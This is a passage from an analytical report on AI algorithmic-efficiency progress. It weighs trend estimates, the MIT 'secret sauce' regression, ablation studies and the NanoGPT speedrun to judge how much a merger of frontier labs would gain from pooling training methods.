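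Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses rates of efficiency progress from earlier studies to simulate whether AI research could keep accelerating without more chips. Research keeps accelerating in 85% of simulations with the fastest fifth of the assumed rates and in none with the slowest fifth. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by about a factor of ten, more than those of any other input to the calculation.

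Nearly all these estimates come from outside the labs. An exception is Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4x a year, which is useful because he can see Anthropic's unpublished methods, though presumably not those of its rivals. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, compares his guess with the 8-month halving time and an estimate of 3x a year from falling prices, and treats the three as independent sources that closely agree. The prices are for running models rather than training them, so the price-based estimate measures something slightly different.

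### Catching up is faster than leading

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, has the highest headline figure. It estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls after a developer first reaches it. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten tests, it fits a line through the first model to reach that score and the later models that reached it with record-low compute. Over 2023 to 2025, a weighted average of the slopes gives 57× a year and the median gives 16×. After considering other evidence, the author expects 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

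Progress at the frontier is the improvement in the most capable models that comes from better methods when compute is held fixed. Catching up to the frontier can be faster for two reasons. A follower knows that the goal is achievable, and it can use a more capable model to produce training data, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, because trend studies usually count only a model's own final run. A lab that already has the best model has no better one to learn from, so merging with its rivals would not save it compute in this way.

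The individual lines also vary widely, from 2x a year at one score to about 30,000x at another. The 30,000x line starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an exceptional amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Methods did not improve that much in a week. But even without Grok 3, the line shows an improvement of more than 3,000x a year.

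In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that later models are more likely to have trained towards the tests and to use more compute to answer. The critic also blamed the result on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, but removing both only reduced the average to 44x and left the median at 16x. The critic still expected the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold within a year, and agreed that 3x is too low for catching up.

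Policy papers sometimes combine the catch-up rate and the frontier rate. *The Closing Window* (2026), about governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, quotes a range of 3x to 60x a year. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for that paper, which is about whether people with little compute could later train dangerous models, but the frontier rate is more relevant to a merger of leading labs.

### Methods beside the growth of compute

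The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about 5x a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates about 4x a year over the past decade, and attributes this to compute per dollar growing 1.5x a year and spending growing about 2.5x a year. Methods therefore improve faster than chips, but compute has grown at least as fast as most estimates for methods because developers also spend much more each year.

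If methods improve 3x a year and compute grows 5x, effective compute grows 15x. Methods then account for 41% of the growth on a log scale, which suits factors that multiply. If methods also improved 5x a year, they would account for half. The table converts each frontier estimate this way, with shares rounded to the nearest 5%.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain from methods | Range | Share of growth if compute grows 5x |
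|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers since 2012 | 2.5x | 1.4x to 8x | 35% |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.4x | 40% |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Matching GPT-2's loss, 2019–2026 | 2.5x | not given | 35% |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Capability across 38 tests | 6x | 1x to 50x | 55% |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10x | 2x to 50x | 60% |

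AI 2027's claim that methods provide about half of progress is in the middle of this range but higher than the long-run record. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that from 2014 to 2023, methods provided a gain of about 22,000x while physical compute grew about a million-fold, so methods account for 42% of the combined gain on a log scale. The 22,000x is an extrapolation beyond the gains they observed. When they instead divided up the improvement in test scores, methods accounted for only 5% to 40%.

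The value of pooling depends heavily on the rate chosen. Under the lag ceiling, methods could match a 4.5x gain from chips only if discoveries took at least 18 months to spread at 2.7x a year, or about 8 months at 10x. The 60x catch-up rate would overstate the value of pooling, because much of it comes from copying models that the leader already has. At that rate, a lag of four and a half months would be enough to make pooled methods look as valuable as pooled chips, even for labs that were almost level.

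Even 10x may be too high for g, because much of the measured progress may come from running a few existing ideas with more compute.

### What the trends cannot show

The example of five labs that each tripled their efficiency showed that a growth rate does not determine the pooling gain. A trend study can also record progress where there was none. Suppose lab A releases a model in January that took 10 units of compute to train, and lab B matches it in July with 5 units. The study would record a doubling of efficiency in six months, or 4x a year, even if lab B already had its better method in January and lab A still lacks it. In that case methods would not have improved, but pooling them would double lab A's efficiency.

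Comparing models from different labs can make a gap between the labs look like progress over time. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Ho and colleagues (2025) warn that treating this as a monthly trend would imply an improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million times, per year. The sensible reading is that OpenAI was already more efficient than xAI. The comparison is therefore poor evidence about the pace of progress but good evidence of the kind of gap that matters in a merger.

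The statistical models mostly hide such gaps because they assume that all labs have equally good methods on any given date. The researcher who wrote Epoch AI's review made this assumption in an earlier paper and now calls it "clearly false". Parker Whitfill, an economist at the evaluation nonprofit METR, has argued that the assumption could bias the results in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than the paper estimated. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) avoids the problem by estimating a separate effect for each developer as well as for each period.

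Secrecy also limits the data. The 2024 language study took its models from about 200 papers plus 25 tests of its own, so it mostly measures published methods. MIRI's calculation leaves out proprietary models without good compute estimates, such as OpenAI's o1. The labs most likely to merge are therefore the ones whose progress outsiders know least about. Cunningham and colleagues list efficiency growth inside labs among the biggest unknowns that company data could resolve.

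Most of the trend estimates also count better data as an improvement in methods. The formula in Ho et al. (2024) doesn't distinguish a model that needed less text because the text was better from one whose algorithm made better use of it. Epoch AI's review suggests that data may account for most of the gain. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency had improved 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient, although the two designs are not that different. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including environments for reinforcement learning.

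The distinction matters for a merger because data bought by one lab tend to stay there, whereas ideas spread between labs. If data drive much of the trend, the leader may lack more of what its rivals have than the spread of published ideas suggests. This would be less true if the labs buy similar data from the same suppliers.

Most estimates also give little information about post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues (2024) left it out deliberately, and the later studies capture it poorly because few developers disclose how much compute they use for it. Epoch AI's review found only rough figures: an informal estimate of 3x a year that Anthropic once gave without explanation, and a gain of about 10x for early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests. If pre-training and post-training each improved 3x a year and the gains multiplied, the total would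 be 9x a year, close to the review's best guess, but the post-training figure in that calculation is Anthropic's unexplained estimate.

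## Estimates of how far labs differ in efficiency

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT, gives the most direct estimate of how far labs differ in efficiency. It finds that some developers are up to 61 times as compute-efficient as others. Most of this gap, which is far larger than the 3.5- to 5-fold gain from pooling chips, disappears when the comparison is limited to labs that might merge.

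### Separating compute, shared progress and developers

The data cover 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most come from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can download, and Mertens and colleagues added closed models from other sources. They measure capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from law to physics, after correcting for lucky guesses. They calculate training compute as 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. They then fit this equation:

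logit(score) = constant + β × log10(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The logit of a score y is ln(y/(1 − y)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. The form follows *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which studied 77 models from 21 families and found that general capability within a family rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

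The estimated slope β is 0.789, so ten times the compute takes a model from 50% to about 69%. The period term represents shared progress and has one value for each of three release periods, which last 9 to 12 months. The developer term represents developer-specific efficiency and has one value for each developer. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

Dividing a developer's term by β (0.789) converts it into orders of magnitude of compute. Microsoft's term is 1.407, which converts to 1.78, so its models score as if they had used about 60 times (10^1.78) as much compute as they did.

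The arithmetic behind the paper's other headline figures is also correct. The term for the last period is 0.692, which gives 7.5x for shared progress since the first period, or about 3.5x a year. But the term for the middle period is 0.702, so the regression shows no shared progress between the middle period and the last. The 7.5x also depends on the sample. It falls to 2.2x with only the ten main developers, and rises to 51x with only the larger half of those developers' models.

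The nearly 5,000x growth in compute is from Meta's Llama 2 70B (about 8 × 10^23 FLOP), the best-scoring model of the first period, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (about 4 × 10^27 FLOP), the best-scoring model of the last.

### What the 61x compares

Nvidia is 61x as efficient as a baseline group of small developers, many of which probably adapt other people's models. Microsoft is almost level with Nvidia, and 01.AI, a Chinese start-up, is third at 23x. The least efficient of the ten main developers are DeepSeek at 2.3x and Meta at 4.8x. Nvidia is therefore about 27x as efficient as DeepSeek.

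The gain from a merger depends on how far the leading lab is behind the best recipe, so even 27x is not an estimate of the gain from pooling. The developer terms can be used to calculate that gap roughly. The table shows how much each of the five labs with the most computing capacity at the end of 2025 would gain from adopting a more efficient developer's methods. xAI has the highest estimated efficiency of the five.

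| Lab | Efficiency relative to small developers | Gain from Nvidia's recipe | Gain from xAI's recipe | Gain from xAI's recipe, larger models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10.5x | 5.9x | 1.3x | 1.7x |
| Google | 6.2x | 9.9x | 2.2x | 6.6x |
| Anthropic | 8.7x | 7.1x | 1.5x | 2.9x |
| Meta | 4.8x | 12.9x | 2.8x | 52x |
| xAI | 13.4x | 4.6x | 1x | 1x |

OpenAI has the most chips of the five labs and, if these efficiencies still held at the end of 2025, the most effective compute. It would gain 1.3x from xAI's methods and 5.9x from Nvidia's, compared with 3.5x from pooling all five labs' chips. On these estimates, OpenAI would gain more from pooling methods than from pooling chips only if Nvidia's recipe worked for the largest training runs.

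A developer's efficiency advantage with small models probably wouldn't carry over to large ones. When Mertens and colleagues repeat the regression on the larger half of the main developers' models, Nvidia falls from first place to last and xAI comes first. OpenAI appears, implausibly, to use compute nearly 700,000 times as efficiently as Nvidia, presumably because Nvidia has very few models in this half. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that the best recipe for small models is also the best for large ones. The slope also changes, from 1.10 for the smaller models to 0.47 for the larger ones. Ruan and colleagues let each family of models have its own slope, whereas the MIT regression uses the same slope for every developer. If slopes differ between developers, a developer's advantage depends on scale and no single multiplier describes it.

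The gains in the table are also much too uncertain to justify their decimal places. One version of the regression covers only the ten main developers and uses Nvidia as the baseline, so it gives a standard error for each lab's gap to Nvidia. OpenAI's gap is 0.913 with a standard error of 0.623, and the slope is 0.885. That makes Nvidia's recipe worth 11x to OpenAI, with a 95% interval from about 0.45x to 260x, even if the slope is exactly right. A value below 1 would mean that OpenAI was already more efficient than Nvidia. The interval is so wide because OpenAI's models are much larger than most of the others, so the regression can hardly separate the effect of a good recipe from that of a slightly steeper slope.

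An exact interval for the 1.3x would require the correlation between the errors for OpenAI and xAI, which isn't in the published results. But the developer terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are within 0.15 of one another, and each has a standard error of about 0.7, so their order means little. Ho and colleagues' comparison of GPT-5 with Grok 4 suggests instead that OpenAI is more efficient than xAI. If OpenAI is the most efficient lab, it would gain nothing from adopting the best recipe.

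Even perfect measurements would settle only the "best recipe" kind of pooling, since labs with equal efficiency can still hold different improvements.

Efficiency also varies widely within each developer. After the regression controls for compute, date and developer, the model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as the model at the 10th. If differences in method explain this, labs don't use their best methods for every model, and a merged programme might gain more by copying one excellent model than by copying an excellent lab's average practice. But some of the spread must come from specialised models and errors in the compute figures.

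### How good the compute figures are

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not disclose the training compute of their large closed models, so the regression uses the website LifeArchitect.AI's own estimates for 16 models. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates are very uncertain but argue that leaving out the frontier models would be worse.

This is the most serious weakness for comparing labs. If the website overestimates a lab's compute sixfold, the lab looks six times less efficient than it is, and for OpenAI an error of that size would cancel the gain from Nvidia's recipe. Such an error is plausible, because the estimate for GPT-4.5 is ten times the compute that Berg and Ho gave for Grok 3, which was still the largest known model five months after GPT-4.5 came out.

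The conclusion that compute drives the frontier is less sensitive to this. If GPT-4.5 had used only as much compute as Grok 3, compute growth since Llama 2 70B would be about 500x instead of 5,000x. On the paper's slope, 500x would still account for about 85% of the rise in the log-odds of the score from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5.

Mertens and colleagues repeat the analysis without the 16 estimated models and again find that compute is the largest source of improvement. This check reveals little about OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI because it removes most of the data on them. It also appears to contain an error. Without the estimates, the best-scoring model of the last period is DeepSeek-V3, for which the paper gives 10^25.8 FLOP, about 80 times as much as Llama 2 70B. But DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, as Dubach notes in a blog post, and the paper's figure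 makes sense only if it counts all 671 billion. With 37 billion, the figure would imply about 280 trillion tokens of training text, far more than any known run has used.

Counting only the active weights cuts the compute estimate for DeepSeek-V3 by a factor of 18, to about 4 times that of Llama 2 70B. Growth in compute would then explain a rise of only about 0.5 in log-odds between the two models, compared with 1.5 in the paper. The total rise calculated from the scores is 1.8, though the paper prints 2.5, apparently carried over from the table for GPT-4.5. So among models with disclosed compute, better methods may account for most of the progress at the top, which is the opposite of what the check is supposed to show. This correction is rough, because a new fit would also change the slope.

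The same error would help explain why DeepSeek ranks last among the main developers. If it affected all of DeepSeek's models equally, the company's efficiency would be about 41x instead of 2.3x, not far behind Microsoft and Nvidia.

### What else can look like efficiency

Nvidia and Microsoft probably owe much of their lead to larger models whose compute the regression doesn't count. Among the main developers, the smallest model to score at least 15% on MMLU-Pro is Nvidia's Minitron 4B, with 10^21.4 FLOP. Google's Flan-UL2, which reached that score in early 2023, used about 50 times as much. Minitron's figure corresponds to about 100 billion training tokens, a twentieth of what Meta used for Llama 2 70B. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and then using distillation, so the figure omits most of the compute behind it. Microsoft trained its Phi models on synthetic data, as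 Ruan and colleagues note, and the regression doesn't count the compute used to generate that data.

Mertens and colleagues deliberately include "teacher models" and good datasets in what they call secret sauce. That makes sense for comparing who can build a good small model cheaply, but it makes the 61x figure a poor guide to the gains from a merger, since the leader could benefit from its rivals' datasets but not from their weaker models.

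Developers can also raise their scores by training on questions similar to those in the test, and the regression would count this as efficiency.

Training after the main run causes a similar problem. The compute figure includes fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) only where the developer disclosed it, and most did not, so a lab that does a lot of undisclosed fine-tuning seems to get more from its compute than it does. The main analysis also leaves out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because the data don't record the compute they use while answering. So the regression, like most trend estimates, provides almost no evidence about reinforcement learning.

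### The choice of test

Estimates of how much methods differ also depend on what the test measures. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, estimated shared progress rose from 7.5x to 11x, and the spread between individual models rose from 41x to 186x. Company-specific methods also mattered somewhat more to the best models' improvement.

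No independent replication seems to have appeared, but Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) come close to one in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used thousands of models, many from the same Hugging Face leaderboard, to estimate the best score developers can realistically reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. For each level of compute, they fitted the score that only about 2% of models exceed, then checked whether models released in the following months exceeded it more often than expected.

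From mid-2024 to March 2025, the limit mostly did not rise on MMLU-Pro and three other tests, but it kept rising on MATH Level 5. The MMLU-Pro result agrees with the MIT regression, which shows no shared progress on that test in its last two periods, although the two studies share much of their data. Zhang and colleagues also found that models score close to the limit straight after pre-training on knowledge-heavy tests such as MMLU-Pro, but start well below it in mathematics and instruction following. Later training therefore has much more room to help in those two areas.

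Methods therefore seem to make relatively little difference to MMLU-Pro scores, at least in this period. A merged programme might gain more in mathematics or programming than the MMLU-Pro figures suggest. Zhang and colleagues did not estimate separate effects for each developer, so their results can't be used to tell which lab would gain. They also caution that their limit could be too low if a rare kind of recipe does consistently better than the rest.

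They also checked for tuning to the test, and found no clear evidence that frontier models had inflated scores on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition. That is some reassurance about frontier labs, but not about MMLU-Pro or small models.

### How compute can dominate while secrets still matter

The paper's abstract attributes frontier advances to scale rather than proprietary technology, but its discussion finds that proprietary technology contributes meaningfully to efficiency gains. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported that computing power matters more than secret techniques. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the paper, stresses in *3 Questions* (2026) that which matters more depends on whether one looks at the frontier or below it.

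The two statements are about different things, and the first is about growth over time. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the log-odds of the top score rose by 2.5. The paper estimates that compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the switch from Meta to OpenAI 0.3, while the two models' individual remainders subtracted 1.3. GPT-4.5 scored well below what its estimated compute and OpenAI's usual efficiency would predict. Compute can therefore "explain" more than the whole improvement, partly because GPT-4.5 made poor use of it or because the estimate of its compute is too high.

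The second is about differences between developers, where the variation in compute makes differences in methods hard to see. Models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, developer effects about 14% and shared progress less than 10%. In some narrower samples, developer effects explain as much as 34%.

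A merger would multiply compute by far less than 5,000 or 1,321. A fivefold gap in efficiency would matter more to OpenAI than the 3.5x from pooled chips, though fivefold is small next to two years of growth at the frontier. Pooled methods could therefore be valuable even if compute explains 80% to 90% of frontier performance. The small estimated gaps between OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do suggest that pooled methods would be worth little, but those estimates are the least reliable numbers in the paper.

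### What an efficiency gap is worth

How much an efficiency gap matters also depends on how one measures capability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a developer with a fixed budget will eventually match one whose spending grows exponentially. It calls a measure "meek" if the difference between their scores shrinks to zero and "mighty" if it doesn't. A test scored out of 100 is always meek because both developers end up near the top. Under a mild condition, an unbounded measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

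The same distinction applies to a pooling gain, which is a simpler case because it is a fixed multiplier on compute. On the MIT slope, a 5.9x gain would raise a model's MMLU-Pro score from 50% to 65%, but it would raise GPT-4.5's only from 85% to 91%, and a better model's by even less. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given chance of success, seems to grow as a power of compute, so a 5.9x gain would lengthen it by the same proportion however capable the model already was. If scores on an old test hardly improved after a merger, that would be only weak evidence that the pooled methods were worth little.

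For simplicity, Fogelson and colleagues assume that every developer gets all improvements in methods. In their example, methods improve 2.8x a year, chips give 1.36x more compute per dollar each year, and the frontier developer triples its spending each year. A follower with a fixed budget then advances at 55% of the frontier's speed. Citing the MIT paper, they concede that a frontier lab may be able to keep some innovations to itself, which would slow the follower down. On measures with an upper limit, the follower would still catch up in the long run, provided that shared progress doesn't stop completely.

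How much slower the follower would be depends on how much of the progress in methods stays proprietary. If the frontier lab kept half of that progress, on a log scale, to itself, the follower's methods would improve only 1.7x a year and it would advance at about a third of the frontier's speed. A merger of frontier labs could move outsiders toward this slower pace if the merged programme stopped its members' methods from leaking.

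### Methods that fit only one firm's models

Fogelson and colleagues also mention innovations specific to one firm's combination of models, hardware and scaffolding, and cite a study by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, a group that overlaps with their own. That study measures only scaffolding, the software around a model that manages its memory and gives it tools and instructions on how to approach a task. It covers 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, using data from a public leaderboard that runs the same model with different scaffolds.

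In the strongest cases, a specialised scaffold matched a general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Accuracy at a given price also varied more with the scaffold than with the model. These savings apply to running a model, so they don't count towards effective compute in training, though a merged programme would still benefit from them.

It is less clear how far gains from scaffolds would transfer between models. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, the same change of scaffold made some models cheaper and more accurate and others worse. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data work, the specialised scaffold helped every model. Gundlach and colleagues expect most algorithmic progress, unlike the GAIA change, to help nearly all models similarly. Specialised scaffolds may also be overfitted to their tests.

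Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, did exceptionally well with Claude models on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit Claude, improving the two together in a way outsiders can't easily copy. They say their analysis isn't enough to show that this is happening.

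If it is, a method could be worth much less to a merger partner than to the lab that developed it. The partner would have everything an outsider lacks, including the weights, and could train its own model inside the other lab's scaffold. But it would have to pay for that training before it gained anything.

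## Experiments on whether improvements add up

The formula for a union multiplies the gains from separate improvements, which is right only if each improvement helps as much in combination as it does alone. Researchers can test this by training the same model with each of two methods alone and then with both. Only the methods differ between runs, so the result isolates their effect much better than a trend line or a comparison of finished models does. In most experiments that measured a combination, the gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. Many methods gave no gain at all when other researchers tried them.

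### Whether a method works in another lab's code

A rival's method has to work in the merged programme's code before it can add anything. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) is the standard test of this. A mostly Google team rebuilt dozens of published changes to the Transformer in one codebase and trained them all with the same settings. They compared the variants with a baseline of 223 million weights on loss after pre-training, three language tasks and English–German translation. Most of the changes made no meaningful difference or made the model worse, although their inventors had reported gains.

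Most of the changes that helped were small, such as a different activation function (the simple curve each artificial neuron applies to its input), or they added weights or slowed training. The other helpful changes were methods that Google researchers had invented in the same codebase. This suggests that part of a method's gain comes from the surrounding code and settings, which its inventors adjusted with the method in place.

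Errors in reimplementing the techniques probably don't explain the failures. Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and the six who replied all confirmed that the new code was correct. They tried tuning only one method, the Universal Transformer, which applies a single layer repeatedly, and it still did worse than the baseline. Two of the 25 configurations beat the first attempt, and the better one cut the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, compared with the baseline's 2.182.

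Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 newer changes (20 counting the unmodified baseline). They tested a model with 1.2 billion weights on 12 tasks, and trained the baseline three times with different random seeds to measure how much scores vary by chance. Six changes seemed to help, six hurt and seven fell within that variation. Only two of the gains remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of changes tested, and the larger added 0.9 points to an average score of 48.3.

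The baseline already contained SwiGLU and RMSNorm, two of the changes that had worked in 2021. Methods that transfer easily tend to become standard, so the methods labs still keep secret may include a disproportionate number that transfer poorly.

These tests somewhat understate the gains from a merger because every method had to run with the same settings, whereas a merged programme could tune each method with its inventors' help. But the code that methods are added to can also limit what is possible. Zhao and colleagues could test only a reduced version of Hyper-Connections, which gives a network several parallel channels between layers, because their shared code did not support the rest. The reduced version lost two points, which may reflect their code more than the method.

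They also found that test loss, the usual basis for a compute multiplier, can be misleading. One replacement for the standard attention formula raised the loss only 2.4% above the baseline's but lowered the score on the tests by 16 points. A merged programme that ranked its members' secret methods by loss alone could adopt one that makes its models worse.

### Rebuilding a decade of progress from its parts

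The 2024 trend study estimated that better methods produced a gain of about 22,000x between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain that gain by measuring the contributions of individual inventions. They replaced one component at a time in a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million weights, usually with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

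| Change | What the component does | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network at a stable size | 1.87x |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Optimiser | 1.67x |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | Tells the network where each word stands | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Activation function | 1.17x |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | A simpler form of normalisation | 1.09x |
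| Newer learning-rate schedules | Set how the step size changes during training | under 1.05x |

They then reverted the normalisation, position encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule together. The separate gains multiply to 3.55x, but the measured gain from all four was 1.33x. Comparing single training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7x.

A wider comparison, with the LSTM (the recurrent design that most language models used before the Transformer), found a combined gain of 7.9x, while multiplying the individual gains predicted 21.7x. This is hardly independent evidence, because both predictions are about 2.7 times too high, so almost the whole shortfall comes from the same four components.

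Gundlach and colleagues compare the effect to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in the Model T. They estimated each gain by removing a component. The separate gains multiply to more than the total gain, which suggests that the modern components depend on one another. If two components instead did the same job, removing either would make little difference because the other would still do it, and the separate gains would multiply to less than the total.

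A lab that measures a secret's value by removing it from its own recipe will therefore tend to overstate how much the secret would add to a rival's. In the earlier example with ten improvements, pooling gave the lab with the most improvements a 2.1x gain at p = 0.5. If the same share of the gain remained as in this experiment, measured on a log scale, it would fall to between 1.2x and 1.8x, depending on which of the two readings is right.

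### Methods that are worth more at larger scale

Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100x at small scale, even with generous allowances for better data, better tokenisers (which split text into pieces) and mixture-of-experts designs (which send each word through a small part of the network). They argue that the missing factor of 290 arises because the most important inventions save more compute at larger scales.

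They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They then fitted a curve to the loss L of each design as a function of compute C, after subtracting 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid:

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows, so its advantage widens. The LSTM needs several times the Transformer's compute to reach the same loss, and this ratio grows in proportion to C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute and 0.28 is 1 − 0.067/0.093. Ten times the LSTM compute therefore makes the ratio 1.9 times as large. The ratio was 7.9x at an easy loss target and 29x at a harder one. The fitted curves put it at about 77x at 2017 compute levels and 352x at 2023 levels, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

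The other scale-dependent change is the move to the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Under the 2020 rule, the number of weights grows with compute C as C^0.73 and the amount of text only as C^0.27, whereas the Chinchilla rule increases both at almost the same rate, so the 2020 rule gets further from the best split as compute grows. Switching rules gave a 3.7x gain in effective compute at the 2023 level. The same formula gives about 250x at Grok 3's compute, though a lab would presumably have noticed such a bad rule long before then.

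Together, these two changes and a scale-independent factor of 2.6 give a gain of about 3,360x, which is 6.5 times smaller than the trend estimate. The two changes supply 88% of the gain on a log scale, so most of the measured progress may come from growing budgets. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew from 77x to 352x as budgets grew, without any new invention, yet a trend study would count that growth as better methods. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained on increasing amounts of compute. Their efficiency rises 63% a year when measured against an LSTM but doesn't rise at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

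The extrapolation is the weak part because it covers compute thousands of times larger than the biggest runs, all of which fitted on eight ageing GPUs over three days. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the total gain would be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x, though the two scale-dependent changes would still provide most of it. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might scale better, since researchers have worked for years on scaling Transformers and very little on scaling LSTMs.

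If these estimates are roughly right, there is less to pool than the trend suggests. The scale-independent changes since 2017 add up to a 2.6x gain over six years. Including the rough figures for data and tokenisers raises this to about 13x, or 1.5x a year. If methods take a year to spread between labs, pooling would therefore gain at most about 1.5x, instead of the 3x implied by the trend. This counts only published methods, and the data figure is a guess.

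The other implication favours merging, because a secret method that improves with scale is worth more on the merged chips. The gain from methods and the gain from chips are then no longer separate factors. Suppose a rival has a method worth 2x at the leader's present scale. If the method improves with scale as the Transformer did, it would be worth about 2.8x on 3.5 times as many chips. If its value grew as steeply as the Chinchilla correction does at large budgets, it would be worth 3.8x.

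Pooling secrets would give a merged programme a method comparable to the Transformer or the Chinchilla rule only if a member already held one. The inventors of those two published them, and the experiments don't show whether any lab now holds something comparable. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such a method could look worthless, or even harmful, in small tests. A merged programme could therefore also find methods that no member had enough compute to test alone.

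### The NanoGPT speedrun

Keller Jordan hosts a contest that is the best public record of many people's improvements combined in one recipe. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), entrants train a small language model on eight H100 chips until its loss on a public collection of web text falls to 3.28. The fastest run wins, and entrants may change almost anything except the text.

The starting point, in May 2024, was a training recipe by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, that took 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 people had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds), according to a summary by 4o4 AI. BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results* reports that an automated system from the company Recursive later cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. That is about 35 times as fast as Karpathy's recipe.

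When the record reached three minutes, training took 0.73 billion tokens of text instead of 10 billion, so most of the speed-up by then came from learning more from each token. Few single changes were large, and the 77 records averaged a gain of less than 5% each. Among the larger ones, the Muon optimiser cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a 1.26x speed-up, and a new attention pattern later gave 1.43x. The forum post *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 later changes that saved between half a second and four seconds each. Six of them were pure engineering and accounted for about a third of the savings.

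The speedrun shows that dozens of people's ideas can work together in one recipe, but not that their separate gains multiply. Each record measures the gain from adding a change to all the earlier ones, so these gains multiply to the total by definition. Ideas that worked alone but didn't improve the current recipe never became records.

Some of the speedrun's methods have worked elsewhere. GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models, were trained with Muon. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), says that many of the latest improvements in nanochat, his separate codebase, came from the speedrun. Nanochat can now train a model that beats GPT-2's 2019 score in three hours for about $73. Training GPT-2 cost $43,000, though cheaper computing accounts for part of the saving.

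Results on a small model can't establish whether the gains hold at larger scale. The contest's standard model has 124 million weights, and Jordan concedes that some of the tricks probably won't scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network. He reports one test at twelve times the size, in which the October 2024 recipe trained a model of 1.5 billion weights to GPT-2's level on one benchmark for $233 instead of $576, a gain of 2.5x. On the small model, the same recipe was then about 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the original. The contest also excludes better data and doesn't measure anything a user would notice.

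AI agents may reduce the work of combining methods. METR (2026) counted four official speedrun records by AI agents as of April. Prime Intellect, a company, set agents to work on the speedrun and published about 10,000 run logs. It found the agents very good at combining methods and tuning settings but poor at coming up with new ideas, so they needed new human records to keep improving. A merger would give such agents the supply of other people's ideas that they lacked.

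### Why gains fail to multiply

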